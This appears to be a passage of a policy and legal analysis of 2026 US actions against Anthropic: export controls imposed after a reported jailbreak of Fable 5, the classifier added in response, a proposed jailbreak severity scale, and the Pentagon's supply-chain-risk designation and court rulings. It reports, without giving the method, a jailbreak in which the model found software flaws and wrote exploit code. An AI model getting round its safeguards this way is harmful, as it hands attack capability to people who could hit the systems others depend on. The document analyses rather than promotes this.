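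Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model identified several software flaws for the researchers and wrote code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding to the administration, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so a false alarm would have hurt Amazon too.

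The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks, the former AI czar, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model and that the company refused. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein relayed this version in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). In it, officials turned to export controls only because Anthropic had put keeping its consumer model on sale ahead of safety. Politico also reported that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions such a request. The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

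The June 12 letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Anthropic now needed a license to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

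Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter:

- **Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the U.S. Code**, part of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
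- **Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations**, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lutnick named the kind of risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts about how these models created it, so two news reports that seem to conflict can both be right. Reuters reported that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere, while Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. The link to the jailbreak comes from Anthropic, Sacks and the press.

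Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, although Lutnick had not ordered it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking traffic from abroad would not have been enough, since the ban also covered foreign citizens living in the United States. Anthropic left its older models running. The ban also covered the company's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein pointed out that these might include some of the researchers it needed to fix the problem.

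### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met with officials almost every day after the letter. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. On June 23, Legion, a startup that makes litigation software, sued the government over its lost access (*Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, The Star, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to shut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

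In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign employees. He wrote that the company had made "significant progress" and had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. He also reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* by Axios, whose reporters saw the letter. According to Bove, more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. Export controls still applied to Fable 5, the model for the general public.

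A third letter, on June 30, withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick announced the decision on X, writing that it followed BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 went back online on July 1, after 19 days.

The main terms of the three letters are well documented. Bloomberg published the first, reporters quoted the other two, and Anthropic and Lutnick both confirmed the outcome. Officials' reasons for acting are much less certain. Accounts of Jassy's role and of the request to withdraw Fable come from press reports or from Sacks, who no longer held his post. Axios noted that it was also unclear exactly how Anthropic had resolved the government's concerns when Lutnick wrote his second letter.

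### What Anthropic conceded

According to the June 30 letter, Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks in the models, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the license requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". The promise about future models is the most important because it gives officials a say in products that did not exist when they sent the first letter. The threat of a new license requirement makes the promises hard to break, even though no statute or regulation requires them.

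Anthropic's most concrete concession was to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects dangerous requests, to recognize the behavior that Amazon's researchers had reported. The company said that the classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases and that any blocked request was passed to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocked more of customers' harmless requests during ordinary programming.

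According to Anthropic, CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that summary is fair, it helps the company by suggesting that the original safeguards were already good, as well as the new ones. But CAISI has not published a report to compare it with.

Anthropic's list of commitments was longer than Lutnick's. The company offered the government expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to help the evaluators, and a "significant" share of computing power for government testing and research. It would also give officials advance copies of its reports on how attackers misuse its models, and join the Treasury's clearinghouse for software flaws. Anthropic said some of these were new proposals and others were work it had been doing for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much it gave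 up because of the letter.

The company also proposed a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
2. How many different kinds of attack it helps with.
3. How little work it takes to turn it into an attack.
4. How easily others can find it.

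Such a scale would give officials a standard they lacked in June for deciding when to intervene. It also suits Anthropic, because the first criterion gives a low score to a jailbreak that only matches what other models already do, and that was the company's main argument against the letter.

Anthropic had business reasons to settle quickly. It had filed confidentially to go public, and Bove observed that investors would worry about a government that could turn off the company's models at will. Spending on cooperation could lower that risk, whether or not Anthropic believed officials had been right.

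### Whether using a model counts as an export

The first question in the legal dispute is what the government was controlling. A model's weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself and anyone who has them can run a copy. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses Fable 5, so a control on the weights alone would have affected foreign employees who work with them directly, but not ordinary users.

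Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole and treated remote use as an export. BIS had previously concluded, in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that letting a foreigner use software on a remote server was not an export, provided that the company handed over no code or controlled technology. Mayer Brown noted that companies had relied widely on these opinions and that they were still on the bureau's website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS needed more authority to control remote access.

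Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* makes the most detailed case against the government's reading. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the underlying technology. A Fable user gets answers to questions but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

The government could reply that a model's answers can give away the technology. In distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed export rule explicitly excludes that version. If the possibility of slow and difficult copying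 does not make a program controlled technology, it is hard to see why it should for a model.

Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework "facially plausible" and suggested another legal basis for the same result. If a model's answer contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks, the answer might be controlled technology, and Anthropic clearly releases its models' answers to users. This theory would justify stopping dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. The letter did not rely on this theory, since it named the models, not their answers.

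The second legal ground, section 744.22, concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, yet the license requirement covered every foreign person. Officials could reasonably argue that a ban limited to a few countries would be easy to evade because a spy can open an account from anywhere, but that argument would apply to almost any online service. Mayer Brown accepted that public information about the models' hacking ability gave the government some basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for requiring a license for every foreign person on that basis.

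On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in Section 4817 before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether other available models had the same abilities, what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted, and who would decide.

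These objections are strong enough that the government might well have lost at a full hearing, particularly on remote use. Anthropic still took the models down within hours, because it faced criminal penalties if it ignored the letter and turned out to be wrong about the law.

### The security case and Anthropic's objection

The government's best argument rests on Anthropic's own description of Mythos 5. The company wrote that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was the same model with filters, so a serious failure of the filters would have given the public something close to Mythos 5. A credible company had just reported a failure. Sacks described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon", and on the day that Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear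 weapons.

Officials had little time to check how serious the failure was. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Dilyn Loveless (2026) set out the case for acting first. If a jailbreak might give foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course is to stop access and argue about the technical merits later. A company can recover from a few weeks without a product, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. This reasoning is sound if the danger was as large as officials believed.

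Anthropic's tests suggest that it was much smaller. The company gave the same problems to eight older and weaker models, and several of them found the same flaws. All eight, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the demonstration of how to exploit the one flaw, so the ban could not have kept that particular ability from China. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this result, and its tests covered only what Amazon's researchers had reported, not what a determined attacker might have done with the same opening. But the administration has published no evidence of its own, and the cybersecurity experts who signed the open letter supported the company.

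Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It says the letter met none of these tests. It also argues that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, nearly every new release in the industry would stop.

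Anthropic's complaints about transparency and clarity are well founded. The letter was private, and it explained how to apply for a license but gave no criteria for lifting the requirement. The complaint about fairness depends partly on whether officials first gave the company a real chance to fix the problem, as Sacks maintained. It is stronger as a complaint about unequal treatment, since the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on competitors' models with comparable abilities. Anthropic has published its technical evidence, but nobody outside the government can properly weigh the two sides until officials publish theirs.

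Some observers suspected retaliation, because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon over limits on the military's use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by celebrating the controls. There is also evidence against retaliation: the warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, officials also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 that month, and Lutnick withdrew the controls in less than three weeks. The dispute may have made officials less willing to trust Anthropic, but there is no direct evidence that it caused the letter.

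The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls were the wrong tool because they work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as a crate with a serial number that inspectors can trace. This is a good argument about models that people can download, but it is less convincing for Fable 5, because Anthropic ran the model on servers it controlled and could cut everyone off in an evening. The problem was instead that the company could not separate foreigners from Americans, so a rule about exports also became a ban on domestic use.

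### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who leads BIS, defended the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. S&P Global (2026) reported that he confirmed there had been no interagency review and said none was required. An ordinary license application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but BIS does not need their formal approval for an is-informed letter. Kessler may be right about the regulation on military intelligence, but his response does not clearly answer the House members' question about Section 4817, the letter's other basis.

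Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, asked whether Jassy had prompted the decision. Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job. He did not describe any test that CAISI had carried out before June 12 on the reported weakness.

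Ami Bera, another Democrat, asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer come forward when the June 2026 order was voluntary. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's process. His answer supports Conner's argument that developers cannot safely refuse the review, and it is better evidence than anonymous accounts because a named official gave it in public. It does not show why OpenAI had agreed to restrict GPT-5.6, since Kessler spoke after that model's release.

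Letting the government test Fable 5 before its launch did not fully protect Anthropic, which received the letter three days after it. A developer could conclude that it needs to take part in the review and also do what officials ask once the model is on sale.

Members of both parties were uneasy about how BIS was using its powers. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Republican Keith Self asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. BIS wanted to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but by CSIS's count it had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national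 security".

### A published rule: remote use of advanced chips

In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed another remote-access problem, this time through a published rule. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centers elsewhere. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to export or transfer such chips if the party knows they will go to a data center that supplies a significant amount of computing power to companies from China, Macau, or other countries under a U.S. arms embargo.

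The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the export regulations' measure of computing power. Operators cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several linked data centers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. American-owned companies in those countries are exempt if the exporter files certain reports.

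| | June 12 letter | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anthropic | Everyone who exports or transfers the chips |
| Whose access matters | Every foreign person | Companies based in, or owned from, listed places |
| Minimum amount of use | None | 12 million units of performance |
| Form | Private letter, later published by Bloomberg | Public regulation |
| Time to adjust | None | 90 days for data centers that already serve such customers |
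| Public comment | None | 60 days, starting when the rule took effect |
| Exceptions | None at first, then a list the government could change at any time | Written into the rule, including one for the systems that recommend products and posts |

The rule also avoids the hardest legal question about the June 12 letter, because it does not treat renting computing power as an export. The license requirement applies to the chips themselves, when someone ships them, transfers them or changes what they are used for. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), concluded that the rule narrows BIS's old position on remote access without fully overturning it. BIS therefore took a more cautious view of its powers in the rule than Lutnick had taken in a private letter about models five months earlier.

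BIS issued the chip restrictions as an interim final rule, which took effect on the day of publication, with comments to follow. That weakens the argument that only a private letter is fast enough. Officials still needed time to write the rule, and a letter was probably the only way to act on the same day. But they could have followed the letter with a public rule once the emergency had passed. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS use a temporary category on its control list to tell all developers which technical thresholds would cause concern.

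A company can read a published rule, work out whether it applies, and object in writing, though such a rule can also have political origins and unclear terms. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026) describes it as the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang, by then Nvidia's former chief executive. Data centers that miss the 90-day deadline "face future export restrictions", which the rule does not specify, and the commerce secretary can add more countries.

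The same rule formally repealed the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, including its classification for model weights. BIS had never enforced that classification, but it was the only entry on the control list written for AI models. BIS did not replace it, so the published export regulations now contain no threshold for when a developer's next model might need a license.

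## Government contracts as reward and penalty

A government contract binds only companies that choose to sell to the government, whereas an export control can also bind companies that want nothing from it. But officials can write almost any condition into a contract without a new law or a public rule. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that the government, like a private buyer, may generally choose its suppliers and set its terms.

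Those terms can also affect people who never deal with a federal agency. Developers train only a few main models, so a change they make for one large customer may end up in the version that everyone uses. Defense companies build other firms' software into the products they sell to the military, and they have to leave out any software that the Pentagon will not accept. Private customers may avoid a supplier that officials have called dangerous, because they have government contracts of their own or don't want the trouble.

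### Selling to agencies for almost nothing

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for other federal agencies, began announcing AI deals under OneGov, a program in which it negotiates one price for the whole government as a single customer. The price for the leading chatbots was close to zero.

| Company | Product | Price per agency | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
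| OpenAI | ChatGPT | $1 | One year |
| Anthropic | Claude | $1 | One year |
| Google | Gemini | $0.47 | Through 2026 |
| xAI (announced in September) | Grok | $0.42 | 18 months |

The companies plainly offered the discounts for reasons other than the immediate revenue. An agency that builds its work around a product finds it hard to give up when the discount ends. The low prices also made the companies useful to an administration that wanted agencies to adopt AI quickly. Taxpayers saved money for a year or so but may pay more later. There is no direct evidence that any company got lenient treatment in return.

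By July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office had also signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, though the Pentagon could spend much less. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The ruling also describes the company's later dispute with the Pentagon in detail.

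These agreements probably mattered more for access than for money. By the time it signed, Anthropic had a Top Secret clearance for its facilities, which took 18 months of vetting, and the highest certification for handling unclassified government data in the cloud. Competitors without such approvals cannot easily take over the same work. But a company that has spent years getting them has a lot to lose if the government changes its terms.

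### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, made the content of a model's answers a condition of sale. Trump signed it on July 23, 2025, the day his administration released the AI Action Plan. It limits agencies to buying large language models, the systems behind chatbots, that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory.
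- **Ideological neutrality.** The developer should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Contracts must include these principles. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor violated them and did not fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing its system. A vendor can mostly comply through disclosure, for example by giving the agency the standing instructions that steer the model and the results of the vendor's own tests. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance in December 2025.

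The government has a reasonable interest in accurate tools, and the order cites a real failure, in which a model changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures users requested. The order covers only what agencies buy, and in it Trump wrote that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But there is no agreed test for neutrality. The order's main example of a forbidden dogma is diversity, equity and inclusion, a target of Trump's own party, so a cautious vendor may pay more attention to one kind of bias than to another. The disclosure route makes the order milder than its title suggests, but an official who wants to end a contract could still find grounds in its vague principles.

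### The demand for all lawful uses

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave the public, allowing foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. But the terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human making the decision.

In the fall of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

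In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, Amodei gave a different reason for each exclusion. He argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not protect people enough. On weapons, he said Anthropic's testing had convinced the company that Claude was not reliable enough for a task in which a mistake could kill people.

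Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reported. The dispute was therefore mostly about who would decide in doubtful cases. Michael testified in a written declaration that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander would probably not want to depend on such a call during an attack.

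In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) made the broader case for the Pentagon on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He argued that a military that relies on a supplier's model faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over some of the model's lawful uses, and that a company that wants such control can decline the business. This argument does not depend on Anthropic having meant harm.

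Anthropic had in effect accepted that last point. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides could not agree, and he wrote publicly that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". Up to this point, the dispute was an ordinary one between a buyer and a seller, and the Pentagon could end it by changing suppliers.

### The deadline

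Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to an account by Anthropic's head of policy that the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions.

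The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the military to use and the second that it is too important to do without.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide what the Pentagon wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on Truth Social and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

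About an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have barred Amazon, which works for the Pentagon, from supplying Anthropic.

Civilian agencies acted quickly, including some with no role in defense. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, as did the General Services Administration's AI service for agencies. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The next day the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use the model.

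### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on the evening of February 27, hours after Hegseth's post. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said in its published account that the deal protected three limits of its own. These ruled out using the models for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, and for high-stakes automated decisions about people.

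OpenAI described several safeguards to support these limits. It would run the models only in the cloud, so the Pentagon could not install them directly in a weapon. It would also keep control of its safety software and keep employees with security clearances involved. The contract cited current laws and Pentagon policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI said these would still apply even if the government later relaxed them. Days later, after criticism, Altman announced that the company was adding an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

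xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified systems earlier that week, Axios reported.

Anthropic wanted to forbid two uses whether or not the law allowed them. OpenAI sought to prevent the same uses but accepted lawfulness as the standard, relying on existing law, its own software and its staff. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater". He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost the customer, but he had a point that a safeguard based on existing law does little about uses the law doesn't cover.

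OpenAI's account also raises a problem for the Pentagon. If it is accurate, the Pentagon accepted a supplier that runs its own safety software on the models the military uses, which is more technical control than Anthropic had. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, and it had no technical means of enforcing its two exclusions, which existed only in the contract.

### The March 3 determination

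Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice the next day. He relied on two laws that Congress had passed to protect government computer systems from sabotage and spying:

- **Section 3252 of Title 10**, which grew out of a 2010 defense bill, covers the Pentagon's national security systems.
- **Section 4713 of Title 41**, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, lets the heads of agencies exclude a supplier from a wider range of purchases.

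The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and to apply the ban to contractors.

Michael set out the reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. He thought the risk had grown because Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a role in approving operations, and acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". He also cited an Anthropic executive's question to a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to that use.

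On the morning of March 4, after Hegseth had signed the determination, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote.

### Judge Lin's ruling

Anthropic filed in two courts on March 9 because each law has its own route for challenges. It challenged the Section 3252 designation and the president's order in a federal trial court in California. Judge Lin suspended both on March 26, and her final judgment on August 27 was mostly for Anthropic. A company excluded under the 2018 act can challenge the exclusion only in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, and must do so within 60 days (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

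Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. She relied on the officials' own words, including Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and Michael's references to the press. She also relied on timing, because no official had recorded a supply chain concern until the argument became public. Anthropic's restrictions had by then been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon cleared the company for classified work and praised its product.

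The government answered that Anthropic had argued for AI safety for years without penalty, and that officials acted only when it refused a contract term. The February 24 meeting supports this, because Hegseth made his threat conditional on Anthropic refusing that term. But wanting a better contract does not explain why Hegseth told military contractors to stop all business with the company, or why Trump extended the ban to agencies that have nothing to do with war. The evidence fits a mixture of motives, and the broader measures are stronger evidence of an intent to punish.

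Lin also rejected the designation under Section 3252 itself. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as describing secret attacks, whereas Anthropic had openly refused a contract term. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

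The Pentagon had skipped steps as well. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was available and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He wrote that none was available but did not discuss any. The Pentagon's regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead.

The government's explanation changed during the case. Michael first told the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. The government's lawyers then argued that the company might secretly corrupt a future version. That is possible in principle, and tests might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this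 respect than any other AI model, so its only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was its distrust of the company.

Lin also ruled that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process because it gave the company no warning of the accusations and no chance to answer them before the ban. She pointed out that a short exchange could have corrected the mistake about remote access. The government did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and conceded that no statute allowed it.

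The judge, however, rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier through normal procedures.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

In the Washington case, three judges refused on April 8 to suspend Anthropic's exclusion while they considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI while the United States was fighting Iran.

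Two of the judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, focused on AI's unpredictability at the May 19 hearing. "This is a fundamental black box," Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Nearly all the outside groups and individuals who filed briefs supported Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists former military leaders, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google among them. Rozenshtein, who had found the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 plausible, also sided with the company in this case. Thayer filed the only brief listed for the government.

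On September 25 the court upheld the exclusion 2–1. Katsas, joined by Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its view that Claude posed a security risk of the kind the 2018 act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes the main reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The company and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether their contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was still under way.

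Lin had considered the same kinds of incidents and given them little weight. In the one refusal she described, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, while the Pentagon had a special version. Anthropic worked with the CDC to solve the problem. Still, the majority made a fair point that Anthropic can affect what Claude will do without a remote switch, because it shapes the model's behavior in training, before any customer gets it.

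The judges also disagreed with Lin about speech. They concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term that officials there considered essential, not because the company favored more regulation of AI. They found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Hegseth had used the 2018 act's faster procedure for urgent threats, and the majority accepted his judgment that the threat was urgent.

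### Whether the risk requires hostile intent

The two laws define a supply chain risk in slightly different words. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" and ends its list of dangers with "otherwise subvert", while the 2018 act refers to "any person" and ends its list with "otherwise manipulate". A court could therefore reject a designation under Section 3252 and uphold one under the 2018 act without contradicting itself. However, Katsas and Lin did contradict each other about speech and notice.

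Anthropic argued that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop hostile states and other bad actors, so an agency can exclude only suppliers with bad intentions. The majority disagreed and focused on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control", and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow. On that reading, a company that builds limits into a model controls how the model operates, and those limits may deny the military a function it wants.

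This reading has some support in the text, since Congress put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts. There is also a practical argument for it, since a tool that refuses an order in combat is equally useless whether its maker is a spy or a company acting on principle.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied the same rules of interpretation in her dissent and reached the opposite result. Words in a list usually take some of their meaning from the words around them, which here include sabotage and the malicious insertion of unwanted functions. She concluded from the law's text and legislative history that it concerns "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that, on the majority's reading, any contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable would present a certainty, not just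 a risk, of the conduct the law covers.

Her warning is the most serious objection to the ruling. Almost every software license limits what customers may do with the product. A buyer who dislikes a limit can negotiate or go elsewhere, but under this reading the Pentagon can also treat the limit as a security threat and bar the seller from other companies' defense work. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticized the majority for using a dictionary to settle key parts of the case when Congress had already described the threats it had in mind.

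The majority mainly answered that courts should defer to the Pentagon. Judges know less than the Pentagon about which tools the military can safely depend on, and they are not accountable to voters for a lost battle. Those are strong reasons to accept Hegseth's view of how much danger a restriction poses, but they are less persuasive as reasons to accept his definition of a legal term, since courts normally define legal terms themselves.

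The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Its members sell technology under license terms like the ones in dispute, so they have a direct interest in a narrow definition.

### What the exclusion bars now

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility, and that Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required. On November 20, with the petition still pending, Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which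 the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

The government had appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. The D.C. Circuit's decisions do not bind courts in California, so both rulings stand for now.

| Measure | Whom it affected | What the courts did |
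|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of February 27 | All federal agencies | Lin blocked it |
| Hegseth's order to military contractors the same day | Any company that did business with both the military and Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
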